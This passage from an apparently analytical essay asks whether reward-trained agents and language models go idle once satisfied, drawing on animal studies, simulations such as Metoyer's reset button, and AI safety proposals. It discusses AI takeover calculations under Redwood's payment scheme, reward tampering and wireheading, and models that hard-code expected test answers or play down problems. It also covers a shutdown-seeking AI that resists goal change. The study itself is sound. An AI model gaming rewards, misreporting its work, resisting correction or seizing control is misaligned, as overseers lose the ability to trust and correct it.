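An AI might also stop acting without changing its reward or goals, because it wanted only a limited amount and got it. Bostrom doubts this even for an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there were 32 and that they met the specification, then check again. Each test would be less useful than the one before, but the AI would keep testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action served its goal better.

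*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends this argument to agents with many wants. It gives the example of people, who fight for oxygen when they lack it and ignore it when they have enough, but who also want some things without any clear limit, such as a better world. An agent with both kinds of want has no limit on what it wants overall. An AI could satisfy 999 of its thousand wants and still have a use for the rest of the universe if the last want were unlimited.

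That page gives two other ways an apparently limited want can become unlimited. The AI may never be certain that it has succeeded, or it may want to defend its success until the end of time. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking the colour and build defences against anyone who might repaint it. This could harm people even if the AI had nothing against them, much as chimpanzees have lost their habitat to humans who wanted land and wood.

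The argument is right that meeting most of an agent's wants need not make it inactive. The animal experiments support this, since fed monkeys went on to look out of windows. But a leftover want won't necessarily dominate what the agent does. If an AI is 99.999% sure that it has made its 32 paperclips, further checking can raise its chance of success by at most 0.001 percentage points. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if it puts the paperclips at less risk than that and doesn't sacrifice anything the AI values more than the gain. Bostrom's version of the argument includes this condition. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is more alarming because they expect that a superintelligence could carry out such plans safely and with few resources.

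Some people propose making AI lazy instead. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a lazy person might well create a tireless servant if they saw an easy way to do it. A lazy AI could likewise build a hard-working one, or cure its own laziness if that took little effort. They add that companies would not want to sell an AI that gives up easily. The servant argument is a good objection to an AI that only dislikes work, but a weaker one to an AI that also dislikes having large effects on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt, however, that training could instil such a restraint deeply enough to last.

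### Paying an AI to be content

Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy an AI's easily satisfied wants assumes that limited wants lose their influence once satisfied, though only for a while and only in some AIs. Its main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores, and so may cut corners in safety research that people cannot easily check. The proposal compares this AI to a hungry dog that obeys a trainer who controls the food but is less reliable out of the trainer's sight or near a spilled bag of biscuits. It suggests that satisfying the AI's want for high scores, like feeding the dog, would give it less reason to cheat.

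Developers would first find out what the AI wants by offering it choices. They would look for an incentive that it values about as much as a 99% chance of getting whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide. For an AI that wants high scores, the incentive could be a guaranteed reward of 1, which the developers would use to update a copy of the model that they never deploy. The AI would receive this incentive after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, along with a small bonus for good work.

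This AI's goal is the score itself, so giving it the score satiates it and leaves it less to gain from seizing control. Suppose cooperation is worth 99% of the best outcome to it, it is 90% confident that the developers will keep their word, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. It should cooperate unless it puts its chance of a successful takeover above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

The essay sets out the limits of the plan:

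- **Power.** An AI far more capable than people could be almost certain of success, so the payment would no longer hold it back.
- **Hidden ambitions.** Payment does nothing about wants that are expensive to meet, and the AI may conceal them.
- **Trust.** Developers control much of what an AI believes, so it may doubt that they really paid it.
- **Effort.** Without much reward at stake, the AI might stop trying after its code had failed the tests ten times. Training it to try harder might make it hungry again.

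Finding out what an AI wants is another obstacle. The essay's author tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, offering a $50 donation to charity. The model generally denied having wants of this kind. It reluctantly chose the donation in one of two attempts and declined to choose in the other.

This proposal comes closest to the go-quiet hypothesis in its concern that a comfortable AI might make less effort. The author thinks some loss of effort is fairly likely, but finds this reassuring. An AI that ruthlessly pursued reward would keep working for the bonus, however small, so one that slacked off when it was comfortable would probably not be determined enough to take over for the sake of reward.

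### An AI that wants to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. Its designers would make shutdown difficult until the AI had done something useful. For example, they might lock the off switch in a safe and open the safe in return for completed tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would use that skill to open the safe and turn itself off, instead of using it against people. The shutdown would act as a tripwire, alerting the designers that the AI had acquired a dangerous ability.

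The proposal is partly a response to endless checking, which Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. It arises when an agent maximises expected utility, never becomes completely certain of anything, and cares only about reaching at least its target. An AI that wants at least 1,000 paperclips could make a million and still look for ways to be more certain that it had enough. An AI that succeeds in shutting down cannot check anything afterwards. It would also be hard for such an AI to wrongly believe that it had shut down, since by Descartes' argument anything that is thinking can be sure that it exists.

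However, the AI might misbehave to get people to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an image generator that produces disturbing pictures when its users want cute animals. To deter this, they suggest a slow shutdown, in which operators leave the AI running with too little computing power to do anything more. They also think such failures would be relatively safe, because the designers could turn the AI off and try again with a better arrangement.

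Training might also instil a goal slightly different from the intended one. An AI that cared about pressing the shutdown button, but not about its effect, would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. One that wanted to shut down as many times as possible would have a reason to make sure someone kept restarting it. An AI that thought of its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy them all, and perhaps much else with them. One that expected to be turned back on might set up defences for the time it was off.

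Even if the training worked, this AI would be quiet only because it had achieved its goal, and it would still care about keeping that goal. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may resist attempts to remove its wish to shut down, because without that wish it would be less likely to shut down.

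## Which lessons from animals apply to reward-trained AI

Omohundro's chess robot and the shutdown-seeking AI have goals that a designer chose. A large language model gets its goals from training, if it has goals at all. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in large amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as fixing a bug, so the model learns from rewards, as a rat in a maze does. Whether it would also behave like the rat depends on why the rat behaved as it did.

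### What a language model shares with a rat

Much of the animal evidence depends on needs that return, a reward system that works throughout life, cues that acquire value, and an evolutionary history in which animals that sat still died out. A language model has a close counterpart to the evolutionary history but shares much less of the other three.

A rat gets hungry again whatever it does, but a language model has no recurring need signal unless a developer adds one, as Metoyer did. The model runs when a person or a program sends it text, and it computes nothing between requests. New tasks keep arriving, but unanswered requests don't build up pressure inside the network. The model's silence between requests is therefore not a sign of satisfaction, and it isn't evidence for the go-quiet hypothesis.

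A rat's reward system affects what the rat does now and what it learns to do next time. A language model usually receives reward only in training, where software scores each attempt, for instance by checking whether code passes tests. This limits what we can learn from the electrode experiments. The stimulation trained Olds's rats to keep pressing, and a training update would likewise reinforce tampering in a model that stumbled on a way to alter its score. A released model with the same access receives no such update, so it would tamper only if it already had a habit or goal of doing so. A system that kept learning after release would be more like the rat.

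Networks learn to respond to cues that predict reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer suggested by a user. They rewarded only correct answers, so agreeing with the user earned nothing in itself. A random guess would be right a quarter of the time. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion. In animals, how strongly a cue attracts also depends on the state of the body, as it did for the rats that suddenly wanted salt when they were short of sodium. A language model has no bodily needs, though instructions in its prompt can change what it pursues.

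Evolution has the closest counterpart in AI training. Animals that sat still left fewer offspring, and reinforcement learning similarly weakens behaviour that earns little reward. A language model may also inherit some restlessness from the people who wrote most of its training text, since people get bored and curious. But it could imitate a restless person without having any need that drives the behaviour.

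### Whether reward becomes the aim

A model that will never receive reward again might still have learned to want it. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The argument is easiest to see in the simplest version of policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that developers commonly use on language models. After the network takes action *a* in situation *x*, its parameters θ change by

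Δθ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *x*)

Here *R* is the reward, α sets the size of the step, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Reward appears only as a multiplier, so a reward of 1 makes the action more likely, a reward of 0 changes nothing, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The network doesn't have to receive *R* as an input or represent it.

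Turner concludes that reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network rather than expressing how good an outcome is. Turner also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

The equation supports the claim about what reward does, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction. An update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation can include thoughts about reward. Suppose a coding model writes out its reasoning and sometimes considers how the grader will check its work. If those attempts score higher, training strengthens that reasoning too, and can make the model concerned with reward.

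Critics also object that the argument is too narrow. An agent can plan by forecasting the reward from each course of action and choosing the one with the highest, and such an agent is built to aim at reward. Turner later said that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without giving the agent an explicit model of the world to plan with. The distinction is less clear for language models. Their training is usually model-free, but they already know a great deal about the world, including how developers train AI, and they can plan in writing.

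Even much simpler networks can learn something like planning from model-free training. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to find food and survive in unfamiliar arenas. The agents learned to explore in a structured way, remember food patches and plan implicitly. This shows that the type of training algorithm is a poor guide to what the trained agent can do, though it doesn't show that these agents aimed at reward.

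Some critics go further and expect any sufficiently intelligent learner to aim at reward. People seem to be a counterexample. Many say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine, and a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave only the feeling of having proved a great theorem. The critics answer that people pursue reward badly. They argue, for example, that the thought of abandoning one's family for the machine is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures the machine offers. That may explain some refusals, but if every refusal counts as a mistake in pursuing reward, no human choice could count against the theory.

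### Weak and strong desires to wirehead

Byrnes takes a position between these two for what he calls brain-like AI, meaning future systems that plan and keep learning from reward roughly as people do. He expects such systems to have a weak desire to wirehead by default, so they would want a higher reward signal, other things being equal. He thinks it is easy to avoid a strong desire, which would lead them to do anything to get one.

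Byrnes argues that an agent can want only what it has a concept of, and that learning attaches value to whatever the agent is thinking about when reward arrives. Someone who enjoys a slice of cake comes to want cake. An agent that understands itself can also have a concept of its own reward signal, and learning may attach value to that as well. To prevent the weak desire, designers would have to stop learning from ever attaching value to that concept, or find the concept in the network and disconnect it. But an agent that also wants cake has something to lose by wireheading, so Byrnes thinks a single other want is enough to rule out the strong desire.

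Most people fit this description, since they like to feel good but care about other things too. But having one other want seems to offer little protection. An agent with a slight desire for cake and a much stronger desire for reward would nearly always choose reward. The rats that neglected food and water for brain stimulation hadn't lost their other wants, and they worked for food again when they didn't have to choose between it and stimulation.

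Byrnes also distinguishes knowing about a reward from having experienced it. He has never taken cocaine, and although he knows roughly what it would do to him, he has little desire to try it. People become addicted by taking it. A brain-like AI might likewise understand its reward channel well and leave it alone, but after tampering with it once, want much more strongly to do so again. A language model whose parameters no longer change is safer in this respect, because tampering has no lasting effect on the network.

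Byrnes sees a dilemma for designers of a system that keeps learning. They can give it goals only if reward shapes what it values, but if its values came to match the reward signal perfectly, it would wirehead.

### Why training weeds out idleness

The selection argument, which holds that training weakens idleness unless idleness itself earns reward, avoids the dispute about what an agent wants. Soubki and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this kind of selection and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that is visible in a model's output, the change after one update is

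Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

*T* is the average level of the trait, and *s* is how strongly an output shows it. The weight ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when the outputs that training makes more likely tend to show more of the trait.

Suppose a model idles in 20% of its attempts at a task and works in the rest. Half of the attempts in which it works succeed and earn a reward of 1. An update then multiplies the probability of each attempt by 1 + 0.5 × (its reward − the average reward).

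| Situation | Average reward | Share of idle attempts after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Idling earns nothing | 0.4 | 16% |
| The model resets its score to 1, then idles | 0.6 | 24% |
| The task is impossible, so every attempt earns 0 | 0 | 20% |
| The task is impossible, and working costs 0.1 | −0.08 | 20.8% |

On an ordinary task, each training update makes the model less idle. If the model has found a way to tamper with its reward, updates make it more idle, which is how training could produce the satisfied, inactive agent of the go-quiet hypothesis. On an impossible task, training doesn't push the model to keep trying, and a penalty for effort, such as one on long reasoning, makes giving up slightly more common.

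Selection can act only on what a model does. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues found that traits that accompanied good responses became more common, even though the reward did not depend on them. A trait that no response showed could not change. A reset button therefore gains no influence over a model that never presses it in training, however much reward pressing it would have given.

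Selection teaches a model when to stop only if stopping is sometimes rewarded. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes, artificial environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. Doing the task then always earns reward, even when a person would want the agent to hold off. An agent trained this way may have no equivalent of the fullness that stops an animal from eating. The paper also points out that selection continues after release, when a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. This would further discourage idleness, but only if instances of the same model differ in some lasting way, such as in their stored memories.

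### What an active agent might be after

Even if training favours active agents, it doesn't settle what those agents want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that this depends on how much training strengthens a motive because of the behaviour it produces, and on how likely the motive was to arise in the first place.

Under this model, a desire for signal relief could grow during training precisely because the AI cannot act on it. For example, an AI might want a high number in a log file, while the training software uses a separate copy of the reward. If the AI edits the log, it gets the number it wants, but training does not strengthen the desire. If it cannot edit the log, it has to raise the number by doing the task well, and training strengthens the desire along with the work. If the AI gains access to the log after release, it might then tamper with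 it for the first time.

The model's starting point may also matter. Many current models probably finish training without using tricks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer pattern, which would favour behaviours that are already common when reinforcement learning begins. The text a model learned from could therefore still affect its behaviour after a great deal of training by reward.

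Reward-seeking has an advantage over an unrelated long-term goal, because an AI with such a goal has to work out that scoring well serves that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives aimed at doing well in training or at something closely tied to it. For example, an AI might care about being deployed and turn down a high reward if earning it would expose the AI. According to the essay, it is far from certain that such motives will arise. Developers can help an intended motive compete by changing the training instructions to match what the reward encourages, a technique called inoculation prompting. If the instructions permit a shortcut, an AI can take it and still be following instructions.

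Most arguments about which motives training favours are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments. One example is the hypothesis, from the blog post *Physics of RL*, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

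A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts, divided evenly among the kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets practice in 1,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only ten attempts if there are a thousand. The habit of working out what the grader rewards could improve in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, if it carries over between tasks of different kinds.

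*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when this happens. Each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own level of skill, which improves with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective or if its skill improves fast enough to catch up. Adding tasks helps reward-seeking as long as it gives better results on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win, and this relationship is nearly linear on logarithmic scales.

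The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not help attempts that reason about reward. One reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on the same task skills, training may do better to improve those skills without adding reward-seeking. Arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with reward, so training on varied tasks may favour general abilities without favouring reward-seeking. Experimental results are mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured increasing reward-seeking during the training of an OpenAI model, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

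### What each theory predicts

Drive reduction and incentive theory are about what moves an agent at a given moment, whereas the selection argument is about which behaviours survive training. The two theories and the selection argument can therefore predict the same behaviour for different reasons. Drive reduction also requires something that works like a need signal, which a language model would have to acquire in training.

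The selection argument is least informative about a model with no task, because training normally supplies one. It is more informative about impossible tasks, where the result depends on what the grader accepts. Admitting failure will become more common if it gets more reward than the alternatives, but the same is true of cheating. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely do things like writing the expected test answers into their code and playing down problems. Hull's theory predicts that inhibition will build up with each failure until the agent gives up, although its drive remains and would make a reset button especially tempting.

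| The agent | Drive reduction | Incentive theory | Selection argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is satisfied | Stops until a need returns | Loses interest in what satisfied it, but other things can still attract it | Stops only if stopping earned reward in similar situations |
| Has no task | Does nothing, unless boredom counts as a drive | Explores if something nearby attracts it | Falls back on habits from training, which may include finding a task |
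| Can reset its own signal | Resets it, then rests | Ignores the reset, unless resetting has itself become attractive | Resets it if that raised its reward in training, or if training left it wanting the signal |
| Faces an impossible task | Tries, then gives up, and takes any relief on offer | Turns to something else as it stops expecting a reward | Does what scored best on such tasks, whether that was persisting, cheating or admitting failure |

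## Simulated agents that can relieve their own needs

Hull's theory predicts that an agent able to reset its own needs will do so and then rest. No experimenter could give a rat a lever that cleared all its needs at once, but a programmer can write the needs, the reward and the lever into a simulation. Metoyer did this in 2026, and the resulting agent is probably the closest yet to a need-driven animal that can reset its own needs.

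### Three needs and a button

Metoyer's agents have to solve puzzles on small grids. In the first task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In the second, KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. A quick solution earns a task reward of nearly 1, a solution on the last step earns 0.1, and failure earns nothing.

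The agent also has needs to explore, to grasp and to open. Each starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key ends the need to grasp, and opening the door ends the need to open. Drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 0.75. The agent earns a reward equal to any fall in drive, so picking up the key at the start earns 0.25. Because the needs match the steps of the puzzle, an agent that seeks relief should also make progress on the puzzle.

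The game has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. In some experiments, Metoyer made this action set all three needs to zero. Pressing this reset button at the start earns an immediate reward of 0.75.

Metoyer trained the agents, which were small neural networks, for two million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Each experiment had 20 runs with different random starts, and a run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts near the end of training.

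### Satisfied but not solving

Metoyer tried two rates of need growth in DoorKey, each with and without normalisation, a common technique that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience.

| Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
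| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, 71 of 80 runs solved DoorKey without the button, compared with 2 of 80 with it. All 20 runs solved KeyCorridor without the button, and none did with it.

When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents that had the button, their average drive was low, between 0.018 and 0.043, and they got 93% to 96% of the maximum possible relief. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only about one in six, and they usually wandered until time ran out.

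The trained agents also found that the button was an easy source of relief and used it more when their needs grew faster, as the go-quiet hypothesis predicts. They pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew quickly. An agent choosing at random would press it on 14% of steps.

But these agents chose among their actions almost at random instead of coming to rest. Apart from using the button, an agent at rest would mostly repeat an action that has no effect, such as trying to pick something up from an empty square. Metoyer measured the randomness with entropy, which is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and 1.95 for one that picks all seven actions equally often. The typical entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings with the button, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in those without it.

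### Why this was a failure to learn

These agents could earn more by pressing the button and then solving the puzzle than by abandoning the task. Because relief is capped at the starting drive, an agent that never solves the puzzle can earn at most 0.75. In a typical DoorKey layout, which takes 17 steps to solve, an agent that presses the button once and then takes the shortest route earns 0.75 from the button and, after discounting, about 0.82 from the goal.

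Solving earned more than the cap on every layout that Metoyer checked. Where the button was available, the best of the solutions Metoyer compared included one or two presses and earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7, less than half of the available reward, so theirs was a poor strategy even for an agent that cares only about reward.

The training records suggest that most of the agents never learned that there was a trade-off. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically first doing so about 27,000 steps into the two million. But of the 77 runs that found the goal and later failed, only seven had reached a success rate of at least 10% and then lost at least half of it. In the others, the agent mostly reached the goal by chance and never learned to reach it reliably.

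This makes "failed to learn" a safer description than "chose contentment". The near-random behaviour alone could not distinguish the two, because PPO, as Metoyer used it, includes a small bonus for varied behaviour. An agent with no reason to prefer one action over another will therefore drift towards random choices, whether it is satisfied or has failed to learn.

The reward formula partly explains the failure. Without the button, relief guides the agent, because picking up the key earns 0.25 when the need to grasp is 0.5. With the button, that need is usually low. If it is 0.1, picking up the key earns only 0.01, so relief barely guides the agent.

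This can't be the full explanation, because the agents did worse with the button than with no needs at all. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards from the button drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full DoorKey attempt, so it gets most of the available relief before it has learned anything. Normalisation may worsen this by scaling the learning signal to the bursts of relief. Metoyer did not test this explanation. Turning normalisation off doesn't help, because agents with only the task reward then failed in all 20 runs.

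### Charging for relief

Metoyer also charged the agent for each press of the button, in DoorKey with slow need growth and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical length of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

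A rough calculation suggests why the change came between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. When presses carried no penalty, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps. Each need grows from zero to about 0.1 in that time, which raises drive to about 0.03, so a typical press earns about 0.03. That is more than a penalty of 0.01 but less than one of 0.1. The first press of an attempt earns much more, which may be why seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per attempt at the higher penalty. They learned the task, though more slowly than agents without the button.

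The button is worth much less to an agent that can already solve the puzzle, because picking up the key and opening the door relieve two of the needs anyway. On a smaller grid with only those two needs, Metoyer calculated that the button adds just 0.012 to the best possible return. The best policy there stops pressing the button once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114.

A small penalty on relief was therefore enough to keep it from displacing the task in this setting. However, designers can only penalize shortcuts they know about, and the hypothesis is mostly about shortcuts that a capable agent finds for itself.

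### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 were wrong. One of the wrong predictions was that agents would keep pressing and neglecting the task when pressing carried a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer expected about three of the 20 runs to succeed with that penalty, but all 20 did.

Another failed prediction bears on Hull's idea that growing needs drive an animal to act. Metoyer expected agents whose needs kept growing to learn DoorKey faster than agents whose needs stayed down once relieved, but they didn't. The typical agent first solved the task after about 312,000 steps if its needs grew and about 283,000 if they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Needs seem to have helped because agents were rewarded for reaching each step of the puzzle, not because the needs grew.

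The other failed predictions mostly concerned the agents that repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. In DoorKey without the reset button, this happened in none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but in 18 of 20 when they grew by 1/30. Metoyer predicted that the behavior would carry over to KeyCorridor, but it appeared there only briefly during training. Metoyer also expected agents to do this less if they started near the goal early in training, but 10 of 20 still did, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. At the fastest growth rate, these agents kept their need to grasp low, while their other two needs stayed close to the maximum.

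The study covers only two small puzzles, one learning method and small networks. Metoyer did not test other settings of the bonus for varied behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that end up acting at random. The agents saw only part of the grid, but the calculation of the best policy assumes that everything is visible. The button was always within reach, so an untrained agent pressed it constantly by accident. A more capable agent that had learned the task before finding the button might press it once and carry on with the task, as the best policy does. No one could take the button away, so the study does not test whether such an agent would defend it.

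### A drug in the game of Snake

In an older simulation, agents also settled for less than they could have earned. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) builds on Redish's 2004 model of addiction. Normally the prediction error falls to zero once an agent expects a reward, but Redish proposed that an addictive drug produces an error that no expectation can cancel. If the error is always at least 0.1, the value of taking the drug rises a little every time, without limit.

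Behzadan and colleagues tested a simpler version of this in Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit to the usual seeds. The drug gives more reward but makes the snake grow much faster, which shortens the game. In one version the drug was worth 1.5 seeds and added four units of length, and in another it was worth six seeds and added eight. They trained the agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action.

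Agents scored best when the drug gave no reward and no growth. With either rewarding drug, they settled into a stable but worse way of playing and ate slightly more drugs than seeds. That difference was not significant, so the evidence that they preferred the drug is weak. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been stuck with a mediocre policy that more exploration would have improved.

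Their theory does not clearly predict addiction in these games either. They derived a condition that would guarantee addiction and said the stronger drug met it. But on their 8 × 8 grid, the condition requires a drug worth more than 55 seeds, and the stronger drug was worth six.

The drug also doesn't tamper with anything, because the fruit is a real object in the game and the reward correctly records that the snake ate it. The simulation is closer to a study of short-sightedness than of signal relief. It doesn't support the prediction that agents go quiet, since the snakes kept eating, and it only weakly supports the prediction that they pursue the signal endlessly.

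### Curiosity and the random television

Agents rewarded for curiosity provide better evidence for that prediction, because nothing caps their reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents whose reward was the error in their own predictions of what they would see next, so the agents sought out whatever they couldn't yet predict. With no other reward, they learned to play many video games fairly well. They tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times.

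Burda and colleagues then tested a well-known weakness of this design. They built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. Agents without curiosity never found it, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. A corridor becomes predictable after a few visits, but a random channel never does. With 20 equally likely channels, even a perfect predictor would have a surprise of ln 20, or about 3, at every switch.

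The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Like Metoyer's button, it gives the agent control over a source of reward that doesn't help with the task. But pressing Metoyer's button again straight away gives almost no reward, whereas the television's reward doesn't shrink with repeated use.

Later experiments confirm that the attraction can persist. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), even after a curious agent had found the goal, it spent two to four times as long in a room with random noise as an agent trained to reach a particular goal. But its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a harder test, in which the agent carries the television through a maze and can watch it at any time. Only one of the curiosity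 methods beat an agent with no curiosity. As in Metoyer's study, an internal reward that the agent could easily trigger was often worse than none.

The problem depends on how the designer defines curiosity. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, rewarded agents for improving their predictions instead of for making prediction errors. The agents then got no reward on average from random noise, because they never got better at predicting it. In one test, agents could take an action that replaced what they observed with random numbers. Having this action available reduced the range of situations they explored by 12% under the new method and by 33% to 86% under six others. Without the noise, agents using four of those six methods explored more than agents using the new one.

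Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared seven methods on three puzzles, including a harder version of KeyCorridor. When the agents could trigger random noise, the success rates of five methods fell to almost zero. The two that kept working train several predictors and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. Predictions differ for places the predictors have little data on, but after enough noise they all converge on the same average, so the noise stops earning reward. Multiplying this difference by a separate measure of novelty made the agents vulnerable to noise again in these puzzles.

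So an agent with an uncapped reward can become absorbed in a meaningless source of it, much as Olds's rats did. The television can hold the agent's attention without any tampering. The agent measures surprise accurately but is mistakenly rewarded for surprise that teaches it nothing.

### Agents that want no surprises

If seeking surprise keeps an agent busy, we might expect avoiding surprise to make it idle. This is the dark-room objection to the free-energy principle. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested this by rewarding agents for avoiding surprise. Each agent keeps a running record of the situations it has met in the current attempt, and it earns more reward when the next situation is more familiar by that record.

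The agents became skilled in worlds that change on their own. In Tetris, where falling blocks pile up unless the player clears them, an agent with no other reward learned to play almost perfectly, because a nearly empty board is the most familiar one it can maintain. Agents also learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Novelty-seeking agents did badly in the same worlds. In Tetris, they built increasingly varied piles of blocks until they lost.

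These agents could also accept more surprise early on in order to have less later. In one game, enemies chase the agent until it reaches a safe room, but the doors on the way are in different places each time. The best policy is to head for the room despite the extra surprise on the way. The agent discovered this only when given an extra reward for exploring, so avoiding surprise did not by itself make it search widely enough.

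Berseth and colleagues expected that an agent that avoids surprise might find an easy way to do so in a world where nothing happens unless it acts. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) later showed this happening. In a maze where nothing else moved, an agent that avoided surprise stood still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, it learned to catch them, because each catch made the scene more predictable. An agent that sought surprise explored the maze until it reached the goal but left the butterflies alone.

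Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that switches between seeking surprise and reducing it. It favours whichever aim moves its level of surprise furthest from that of an agent acting at random. In the maze, it learned to seek surprise and consistently found the goal.

The agent that stood still in the maze is the clearest case of idleness in these simulations. It had learned the behavior its reward favored, and it stayed at rest because nothing in the maze disturbed it. It would have kept working if it had been placed among butterflies with the same reward. So whether such an agent goes idle depends on how much effort it needs to keep the signal low in its surroundings.

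None of these agents could interfere with their own senses. Berseth and colleagues note that what an agent can observe strongly affects its behavior. If an agent playing Tetris could cover its camera, the board would never surprise it again, and it would have no reason to clear the blocks. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent with its delusion box is a similar case.

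## Experiments on language models

Metoyer's agents began as blank networks and could discover what their reset button did only by accident. A language model has learned a great deal about tests, graders and shortcuts from human writing before its reward training begins. This makes it a better subject for testing a hypothesis about capable agents, but its behavior is harder to interpret. A model that seems worn down by a hopeless task may only be continuing a text as a human author would, with no internal pressure to relieve. Researchers can sometimes rule out imitation by comparing models that learned from the same text but had different amounts of reward training.

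### Models that mark their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports the experiment closest to Metoyer's. Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. In the first condition, the model graded each of its answers from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In the second, the model also graded its answers, but an outside check set the reward. In the third, the model did not grade itself, and the outside check set the reward.

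Africa and Ting first proved that an ideal agent would always choose to tamper under two conditions: honest work earns at most *r* per step, where *r* is less than 1, and the agent can always choose an action that shows the maximum reward of 1. Each step of honest work then earns at least 1 − *r* less than tampering would, however much the agent discounts the future. The result holds because the agent's total reward is uncapped, unlike that of Metoyer's agents.

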